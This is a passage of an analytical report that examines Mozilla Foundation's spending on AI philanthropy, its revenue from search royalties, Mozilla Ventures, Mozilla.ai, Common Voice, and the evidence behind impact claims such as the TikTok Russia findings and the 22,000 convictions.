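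In its diversity results for 2020, Mozilla wrote that it had committed over $480,000, or 33 percent of its awards and fellowships funding, to Black-led projects and organisations. That implies a total of about $1.5 million, which is hard to reconcile with the $5.3 million in grants shown in the accounts for that year. Perhaps Mozilla counted only new commitments, or only money that the awards and fellowships team was free to direct.

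### The $20 million a year

In 2023 Mozilla said it put about $20 million a year into AI philanthropy and advocacy. The Foundation's program spending averaged $19.5 million over the previous two years, so the statement fits the accounts if every program counts as AI work. Some programs, such as the buyer's guide and the digital security fellowships, clearly had other subjects.

If Mozilla kept to the 60 percent share it had planned for AI in 2019, AI received about $10 million in 2021 and $13 million in 2022. A critic who posts online as BohwaZ read the 2024 return as showing almost $11 million for "trustworthy AI". The post gives no breakdown, but the number is in the same range. Mozilla probably spent between $10 million and $20 million a year on AI, depending on how much of its general internet work is included. Grants were the smaller part of that spending under any of these estimates.

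Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance* (2025), a chapter of State of Mozilla, puts the amount "invested in philanthropic programs since 2020" at $125 million. This total is for philanthropy in general, not AI specifically, and Mozilla does not define the period or the programs. If the period is 2020 to 2024, the total averages $25 million a year and equals 82 percent of all the Foundation's expenses, which is higher than the 73 percent that went to programs in 2021 and 2022. If it also includes 2025, the average is about $21 million a year, which fits the returns better.

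### Where the money came from

About half of the Foundation's revenue in these six years was program revenue, and nearly all of that came from its subsidiaries. The Foundation owns the Mozilla trademarks, and the Mozilla Corporation pays to use them. Under an agreement amended in January 2020, the fee depends on the Corporation's royalties, which are mostly payments from search engines that appear in Firefox. The rate changes in tiers as royalties rise. The minimum fee is $11 million or 6 percent of search revenue, whichever is less.

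The Corporation paid $16.3 million in 2020, $19.9 million in 2021, $19.1 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. Each payment was close to 3.7 percent of that year's royalties, so the Foundation's budget rises and falls with the search business. One customer supplied 85 percent of Mozilla's revenue from contracts in 2023. The accounts do not name it, but it is almost certainly Google, the default search engine in Firefox in most countries. Google therefore indirectly helped pay for Mozilla's studies of YouTube, which it owns. Mozilla still funded that work, but the arrangement is awkward for a group that wants to hold large technology companies to account.

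Contributions supplied a little under a quarter of the Foundation's revenue and fell from $11.7 million in 2019 to $6.5 million in 2024. They include small donations from the public and large grants from other foundations, which are often for a specific purpose. In September 2020 the Ford Foundation approved $1.5 million for the fellowships, according to its *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program*. Grantable reports that Ford gave another $583,000 for them in 2024, plus $1.4 million for a joint program to place technologists with organisations in the Global South. The Hewlett Foundation gave $225,000 in October 2023 for general costs, flexible support of the kind Mozilla recommends to other funders. Governments contributed $600,000 in 2023.

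The remaining income, from investments, jumped in 2022 and 2023, and the Foundation's own portfolio can hardly explain the increase. The Foundation reported $20.9 million of investment income in 2022, but Mozilla as a whole earned only $9.4 million in interest and dividends that year, and its investments lost $19.1 million in value. The group's consolidated accounts leave out payments between its own organisations, so the most likely explanation is that a subsidiary, presumably the Corporation, paid the Foundation a dividend. Mozilla also set up its venture fund and its AI company in 2022 and 2023.

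### The complaint about Firefox

Many Firefox users argue that Mozilla should instead spend this money on the browser, which earns most of it and has lost users to Google's Chrome. BohwaZ also objected to cuts in the Foundation's staff while executive pay stayed high. In 2022 Baker received $6.9 million from the Corporation, more than the $5.4 million that all the Mozilla organisations together gave in grants and fellowships.

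The complaint about Firefox was strongest in 2020 and 2021. The Corporation cut its workforce in August 2020, and Mozilla's spending on software development fell from $242.5 million in 2020 to $199.2 million in 2021. Over the same period, the Corporation's fee to the Foundation rose by $3.6 million because royalties had grown.

In the 2024 annual report, Mark Surman, by then Mozilla's president, responded to people who had told him, "I don't understand what Mozilla is today." Surman (2024) wrote in *Evolving Together* that the mission had not changed. It meant improving the web in 1998 and improving AI in 2024. The Foundation is also a charity with its own purposes, and it owns the Corporation, so it has no duty to put all the income back into one product.

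The amounts also weaken the complaint. By 2023 software spending had recovered to $260.7 million. If the Corporation had kept its entire fee that year and spent it on software, that budget would have grown by only 7 percent. The increase might have paid for some useful features but probably would not have won back the users Firefox had lost to Chrome. A better complaint would be about management attention, which the accounts can't measure.

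Mozilla expects to spend about $650 million across all its organisations in 2026, with roughly 80 percent going to core products like Firefox and Thunderbird and 20 percent to trustworthy, open source AI. The AI share, about $130 million, is slightly more than Mozilla's total for five or six years of philanthropy. However, it includes product features and investments in startups as well as grants and fellowships, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier $20 million.

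### Mozilla Ventures

Mozilla announced Mozilla Ventures in November 2022, with $35 million to invest in young companies whose aims fit its own. Mozilla does not expect to get back the money it grants to projects, but Mozilla Ventures buys part of a company and may make a profit or lose its investment.

The Foundation wholly owns Mozilla Ventures, whose gains and losses pass through to the Foundation for tax purposes. The 2023 accounts do not mention the $35 million or its source. Given the unexplained investment income in 2022 and 2023, the money probably came directly from the Foundation and originally from the Corporation's earnings, but this is an inference from the totals.

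The fund was slow to spend its $35 million, or at least careful. In its accounts, Mozilla valued all its stakes in young technology companies, including those it held before the fund existed, at $15.9 million at the end of 2022 and $21.2 million a year later. The increase during the fund's first year of operation was $5.3 million, a small part of the fund's total, although changes in the value of older holdings also affect that figure.

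By late 2025 the portfolio had passed 50 companies, according to Mozilla's *What we're building* (2025). The fund invested in ten of them in 2025, including Oumi, which makes open tools for building AI models, and Roseman Labs, a Dutch company whose software lets organisations analyse sensitive data together without showing it to one another. If the fund is still $35 million, it has invested an average of at most about $700,000 per company, compared with the Mozilla Technology Fund's limit of $50,000.

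Mozilla plans to expand the fund's investments in 2026. The number of companies in the fund does not show whether it is making money or whether those companies treat their users better than competitors do. It is also early to judge, because startups often take most of a decade to succeed or fail.

### Mozilla.ai

In March 2023 Mozilla committed $30 million to Mozilla.ai, a startup and research lab that would build trustworthy open source AI. The Foundation wholly owns Mozilla.ai, as it does Mozilla Ventures, but Mozilla.ai is a taxable corporation that makes its own products, so the money was for staff and development rather than stakes in other companies. The consolidated accounts do not show separately how much of the $30 million has been spent.

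Mozilla.ai, whose budget was far too small to train a leading model, turned to tools for developers who use existing models. In 2025 it worked on three free software libraries, any-llm, any-agent and any-guardrail. Any-llm gives developers one way to connect their software to models from many companies, so they can replace a closed model with an open one without rewriting much of their code.

This is a sensible use of limited money, and it supports the competition that Mozilla made central to its 2024 plan. But the tool makes it just as easy to switch from an open model to a closed one, so whether it helps open source depends on which models developers prefer. Mozilla considers open models as good as closed ones but harder to use. If closed models are better, easier switching will not help open source much.

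John Dickerson, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, became Mozilla.ai's new chief executive in 2025. Mozilla intends to put more money into the company in 2026. Three years after the first commitment, Mozilla.ai's main products are useful to programmers, but the ordinary consumers the 2020 plan was meant to serve would have no reason to know about them.

### Common Voice

Common Voice is older than the AI plan and is probably Mozilla's most widely useful contribution to the field. Speech recognition software is trained on recordings matched with text, and companies that own large collections rarely share them. These companies also have little commercial reason to collect recordings in languages whose speakers don't have much money to spend.

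Mozilla began collecting voice recordings in 2017. Volunteers read short sentences aloud on a website. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches its text, and a recording counts as valid once enough of them agree that it does. Speakers may add their age, sex and accent, which helps developers check whether a system works equally well for different groups. Mozilla releases the collection free for anyone to use, including companies.

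NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, gave the project $1.5 million in 2021. That year the Gates Foundation and the German and British governments together committed $3.4 million, mainly for work on Kiswahili in East Africa. NVIDIA had a commercial interest as well as a charitable one, since more speech data means more developers who need its chips.

From 2021 to 2023 Mozilla used about $4 million that donors had restricted to Common Voice. The amount used in 2022 equaled 29 percent of the Foundation's spending on movement building that year. Common Voice therefore relied on outside funders much more than most of Mozilla's campaigns did. At the end of 2023 it had only $725,000 of restricted money left.

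The collection reached 100 languages in 2022. By March 2024 it contained about 31,000 hours of speech in 124 languages, and volunteers had checked roughly 20,000 of those hours. English has thousands of hours, but some of the newer languages have only a few, which is too little to train a good speech recognition system from scratch.

Te Hiku Media's objection to open data also applies to Common Voice, because a large company can use the recordings without giving anything back to the people who made them. Since October 2025, Mozilla has distributed Common Voice through a new platform, Mozilla Data Collective, where communities can also offer other datasets on terms they choose. Expanding this platform is one of the Foundation's main tasks for 2026.

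## Evidence of impact

The accounts show what Mozilla spent but not what effect the money had. The fullest attempt to assess that effect is an evaluation of the fellowships and awards from the start of 2016 to mid-2020, which Mozilla published in October 2021. Mozilla also reported on the Technology Fund's first cohort and publicised the achievements of individual grantees.

### The 2021 evaluation

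J. Bob Alotta, who ran the Foundation's global programs, and Hanan Elmasu, who directed the fellowships and awards, commissioned the evaluation in November 2020. They hired Simply Secure, a nonprofit design group now called Superbloom, and paused most of the programs while it worked, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Reflecting on the Past, Building for the Future*. Mozilla Foundation says a core support grant from the Ford Foundation made the evaluation possible. The grant was probably the $1.5 million that Ford had approved two months earlier.

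All of these organisations had ties to the programs. Ford was the first funder of the Open Web Fellows. Superbloom discloses that it had worked with Mozilla on other projects and that its executive director had mentored a 2016 Mozilla fellow. These ties did not stop the evaluators from criticising Mozilla at length.

Simply Secure read Mozilla's internal documents, held 47 interviews and collected 84 survey responses, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021). Of the responses, 62 came from fellows and award winners, 15 from the wider community and 7 from organisations that had hosted fellows. Mozilla Foundation reports 52 interviews in its history of the programs. The interviewee categories add up to 52, but the regions add up to 47, so the higher number probably counts some people twice.

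The participants were volunteers and not typical of everyone Mozilla had funded. Eighteen fellows gave interviews but only five award winners did, and 32 of the 47 interviewees were in North America. If Mozilla funded about 200 fellows in five years, as one staff member estimated, roughly a fifth of them answered the survey. Mozilla did not have current contact details for everyone, so people who had left the field were probably the hardest to reach.

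The evaluation also had no comparison group. Simply Secure could have asked applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship what they did next. Without that comparison, it is impossible to separate the effect of a fellowship from the talent that led Mozilla to choose the fellow.

Mozilla hired two consultants, Kenrya Rankin and Ayana Byrd, to write about the programs' impact after Simply Secure finished its first draft. They divided impact into three levels. Individual impact means a person's career advanced or they could spend more time on their subject. Organisational impact means a partner changed its strategy after hosting a fellow. Movement impact means a project changed how people understood an issue, attracted more money to it or brought in more organisations.

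As evidence of individual impact, Mozilla Foundation lists fellows who later took senior jobs. Terah Lyons became head of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, and Amba Kak became a policy director at AI Now, a research institute. The evidence for organisational impact is thinner and rests mainly on Amnesty International's technology division and Ford's own fellowship.

The examples of movement impact call for more caution. One grantee in Chattanooga, Tennessee, reportedly gave more than 150,000 people access to the internet during the pandemic. The city had only about 181,000 residents in 2020, so the figure is more likely the number of people who could have used the network, or the number of times they connected. Byrd and Rankin also chose "standout" cases, which show the programs at their best and are weak evidence of what a typical grant achieved.

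### Findings and Mozilla's response

The programs seem to have benefited participants. Fellows and award winners valued their cohort, the staff and the chance to present work at MozFest, and Superbloom reports that the networks they formed lasted well beyond the funding. Superbloom also found that participants had few sources of funding afterwards. Technology companies recruit more and pay better than charities, so some of the experts Mozilla supported may well have gone to work for the industry it wanted to change.

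Most fellowships lasted no more than ten months. Some fellows found this too short to finish what they had planned, and then the support stopped abruptly, which *Executive Summary* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) calls a "cliff". Fellows placed in other organisations sometimes clashed with their hosts because nobody had defined their role. Some participants from the Global South found the programs too centred on the US.

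The more serious problems were inside Mozilla. When the evaluators asked staff what the fellowships and awards were for, answers ranged from training leaders in "tech activism" to "lifting up good ideas". The Foundation went through three strategic plans in the period. For about 40 percent of the time, the programs had neither a vice president nor a director, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Internal Mozilla Structures and Strategy*. Program officers often had to look after the mental health of 10 to 15 people a day while dealing with funders and hosts.

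Outside money made it harder for Mozilla to keep to a strategy. Funders mostly paid for particular projects, so their priorities tended to override Mozilla's plans, and each program's staff worked separately from the staff of other programs. This experience may explain why Mozilla later advised other funders to give flexible support.

Mozilla's records were also poor. Staff stored information in different places, left large gaps for some years and changed the application questions almost every year. Even sending a newsletter to past participants took a lot of work. Mozilla Foundation's *Impact Narrative* notes that all funding data for one program, the Open News Fellowship, is missing. These problems made it hard for Mozilla to compare its programs or follow its fellows over time.

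The evaluation is inconsistent on the main question of whether the programs advanced Mozilla's theory of change. In their summary, Byrd and Rankin say the data clearly show the programs moving closer to the goals of the AI plan. But *Key Opportunities* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) also includes Simply Secure's conclusion that it was "currently difficult to understand" how the programs influenced the plan's medium- and long-term goals. Simply Secure's conclusion is more convincing because Mozilla published the draft plan only near the end of the period under study, so most of the grants could only fit it in hindsight.

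Simply Secure made twelve recommendations. It advised Mozilla to tie each program to a specific part of the theory of change, agree on a job description with each host, and plan for the end of a fellowship before it began. It also proposed a "ripple map" to track how the programs influenced people and organisations over several years.

Alotta and Elmasu accepted most of the criticism. *Management Response* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) quotes Alotta describing Mozilla in those years as "a tech company figuring out how to be a foundation". The two managers promised a program for former fellows, more technical staff, a communications officer and a diversity strategy that would make sense outside North America. Mozilla had already changed how it recruited senior fellows, linking job descriptions to its goals and letting applicants propose their own timelines.

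These were sensible answers to the complaints about support, but the managers set no deadlines and did not say how they would measure whether the programs were changing AI. Alotta talked about repeating the evaluation five years later, in 2026.

### The Technology Fund's first cohort

*2022 Impact Summary* (Jayasuriya, 2024), which Mozilla published in August 2024, calls the Technology Fund's 2022 cohort a success. It reports that 80 percent of projects had gained contributors, gained users and become more sustainable, and that the same share had built new infrastructure and maintained existing code.

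The cohort had five projects, so 80 percent means four of them. If one of those four had answered no, the figure would have been 60 percent. The teams supplied the answers, and one new user would have been enough for a yes. Mozilla does not give the size of any growth. It could have checked some of the answers against the public records that open source projects usually keep of who contributes code.

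The grants paid teams to build and maintain software, so those two answers show that the teams did their work, not what effect it had. A better sign of influence is whether other developers build on the code. In *Overall MTF Impact Statistics* (Jayasuriya, 2024), two of the five projects reported an increase in such use. That is a respectable result for small teams after a year, but five projects are too few to say much about the fund.

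In its review of 2023, Mozilla wrote that 80 percent of Technology Fund projects had become more sustainable and 80 percent had expanded their infrastructure and maintenance. It did not name the cohort or give its size, so a reader could easily take these figures for results from a much larger group. Both almost certainly refer to the same four of the five projects in the earlier cohort. The next cohort had eight projects, and no whole number out of eight, or out of the thirteen in both cohorts, makes exactly 80 percent, although ten out of thirteen comes close.

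The teams' comments are more informative than the percentages. In *Project Impact*, Jayasuriya (2024) quotes one team whose TikTok analysis tool was useful to other artists and to a doctoral researcher. Another said that teenagers who came to its workshops grew more critical of their own TikTok feeds. A third paid its senior developer in advance for six months of maintenance and security work, which was useful but shows how soon the money would run out. Alotta and colleagues put the teaching program's student count at more than 15,000 by late 2023, but that figure measures only reach.

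The fund gave $233,390 to its first cohort and $1,133,390 to all 23 projects from 2022 to 2024. That leaves $900,000 for the 18 later projects, or $50,000 each, the most the fund allowed. Mozilla must therefore have spent about $500,000 on the 2024 cohort, rather than the $300,000 it had advertised.

### TikTok in Russia

Mozilla's best-known success from the fund is TikTok Observatory. Jayasuriya (2024), in *Impact Story*, writes that the group behind it, then called Tracking Exposed, found that TikTok had blocked 95 percent of content for users in Russia, and that TikTok changed its behaviour as a result. Jayasuriya calls this a "massive impact" from a small team and a $50,000 grant. The order of events in 2022 helps to test that claim:

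| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February | Tracking Exposed receives the Mozilla award |
| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 4 March | Russia passes a law against "fake news" about its army |
| 6–7 March | TikTok announces a ban on new uploads in Russia and, without announcing it, blocks foreign content |
| 15 March | Tracking Exposed publishes its first report |
| 25–26 March | TikTok begins to enforce the upload ban fully |
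| 13 April | The Washington Post reports that TikTok has acknowledged the foreign block |
| 17 June | Six US senators write to TikTok |
| 30 June | TikTok confirms the foreign block in a report of its own |
| 10 August | Tracking Exposed finds some banned content in Russian users' feeds |

Mozilla helped pay for the investigation. The Washington Post's *TikTok created an alternate universe just for Russia* describes the monitoring as part of TikTok Observatory and names Mozilla as its funder. But the team published its first findings 22 days after the award, so it must have relied heavily on skills and software it already had. It had investigated platforms since 2016, with money from Mozilla, the European Commission and others.

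The discovery was also partly luck. The team had planned to study which videos TikTok promotes or hides in its "For You" feed, but did not use that part of its technology for the first report. Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022), in *TikTok content restriction in Russia*, explain that their automated searches from Russian internet addresses began to fail, so they investigated. TikTok's servers still returned the profiles of foreign accounts, but without any videos. The servers would have been unreachable if Russian network operators had blocked the service, so the researchers concluded that TikTok itself was removing the videos.

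This reasoning was sound, and TikTok later confirmed the block. The 95 percent figure is much weaker because it is an estimate, not a count of videos. Romano and colleagues took Russia's share of TikTok's users, about 5 percent, and assumed that the other 95 percent of users had posted 95 percent of the content. Even if that is right, Russians did not necessarily lose 95 percent of what they watched, since many presumably preferred videos in Russian. Jayasuriya repeats the number without saying that it is an estimate.

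The evidence that the research led to TikTok's admission is fairly good. Euronews (2022) and other outlets covered the first report within days. Simonite (2022), in *Pro-war propaganda continues to be shared on TikTok in Russia*, observed that TikTok had been "quieter" about the foreign block than about the ban on uploads. Marc Faddoul, co-director of Tracking Exposed, said in Mozilla Foundation's *One Year of Holding TikTok Accountable* that TikTok admitted the block only when journalists asked about it. Someone else might have noticed the missing videos eventually, but Tracking Exposed documented them first and explained how the block worked.

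Its second report, in April, covered the ban on uploads, which some users had found ways around. Tracking Exposed's *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia* (2022) found that, in a sample of war-related hashtags, 58 percent of posts supported the war and 42 percent opposed it before the ban, compared with 93.5 percent and 6.5 percent afterwards. TikTok's faulty ban probably contributed to this, but Russians also had good reason to avoid anti-war hashtags, since they faced up to 15 years in prison under the new law.

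Mozilla's account of the second report's political effect goes further than the evidence. The team told Mozilla that the report led a group of senators to summon TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, to explain and fix the policy. Six members of the US Senate (2022) did write to Chew and cite the research, but they requested information and did not summon him. They criticised the block on foreign videos, but in their questions they did not ask TikTok to lift it. They asked how TikTok was enforcing the upload ban and whether it would remove Russian state media.

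Jayasuriya also says that the research served as evidence when Chew was called to testify before Congress, but does not say who cited it. Chew appeared before a House committee in March 2023, nine months after the senators' letter, when many American politicians were already worried about TikTok's Chinese owner. The research may have added to the pressure on TikTok, but Mozilla has not shown that it did much to bring about the hearing.

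The claim that TikTok fixed its policy has the least support. The clearest change after the first report was that TikTok closed the loophole in its upload ban. This stopped all new uploads, including propaganda, and Russians were left with an archive of mostly pro-war videos and no foreign ones. A TikTok spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had made no changes to its service in Russia since 6 March and was still working to enforce the ones it had announced. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok content restrictions in Russia* (2022) credits "scrutiny" from the group and others with some changes, but adds that the content it had found was still available.

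By August some foreign videos had returned, including some from Russian state media. Users who followed a blocked account could see its videos in their feed, but not on the account's own page. Some verified entertainment accounts had never been blocked. Tracking Exposed could not explain these exceptions in *Shadow-promotion* (2022). They look more like inconsistent enforcement than a company correcting a mistake.

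For $50,000, Mozilla helped a capable group expose a major act of censorship that TikTok had not disclosed. That is a very good result for a small grant, although it improved transparency and did not restore the open service Russian users had before the war.

### The 22,000 convictions

The largest claim in the 2021 evaluation concerns Paola Villarreal, the 2015 fellow who mapped arrests for the American Civil Liberties Union in Boston. According to Mozilla Foundation, the ACLU used the map in a successful lawsuit against the Boston police, and Villarreal's work helped reverse the convictions of 22,000 people.

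Mozilla gives conflicting accounts of what happened to the 22,000 people. In one place it says their convictions were reversed, and in another that lawyers "commute[d]" their sentences, which would shorten the punishment but leave the conviction in place. It also says they were wrongly imprisoned "across the United States", but a map of policing in one city is very unlikely to have led to releases nationwide.

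The number closely matches a different case. In April 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions because Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory, had tampered with evidence and falsified test results. The ACLU of Massachusetts helped bring that case. If Mozilla means these convictions, they were all in one state, and the courts threw them out because of laboratory misconduct, not because of how the police had patrolled Boston.

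Villarreal may well have contributed to the dismissals. Lawyers dealing with thousands of defendants need someone who can organise and analyse the records, and the ACLU had a Mozilla fellow with those skills. But Mozilla describes only the map and does not explain how it contributed to the dismissals. Public defenders and other lawyers also spent years on the litigation, which began before the fellowship. Mozilla's account shows at most that it paid for a skilled analyst who helped an organisation with important work.

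The fellowship came four years before Mozilla made AI its main aim. It is an argument for placing technologists in civil society groups, but offers little evidence on whether the later plan could change how companies build AI.

### The cuts of 2024 and after

In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30 percent of its staff. Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* reported that an internal email from Nabiha Syed, the executive director, announced the end of the advocacy and global programs divisions. Mozilla would not say how many people lost their jobs. TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* estimated about 36, from a workforce of up to 120.

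Mozilla said it was reorganising to increase its "agility and impact", and blamed a "relentless onslaught of change". The Foundation's 2024 deficit may also have contributed to the decision, though its net assets were large enough that it was in no immediate danger of running out of money.

Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) reports that a spokesperson insisted advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work. The Foundation can campaign without a separate advocacy department, but it will probably run fewer campaigns like the one built around Noah Levenson's film.

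The end of the global programs division mattered more for the grants. The division had commissioned the 2021 evaluation and promised to act on it. The evaluators had warned that turnover among leaders and staff made it hard for Mozilla to learn from earlier programs, and the cuts risked repeating the problem. The cuts also made the second evaluation that Alotta had imagined less likely.

The funding continued after the division ended. In its 2025 annual report, Mozilla says it still supports "public interest technologists and communities" through fellowships, grants and advocacy, alongside its investments in new companies.
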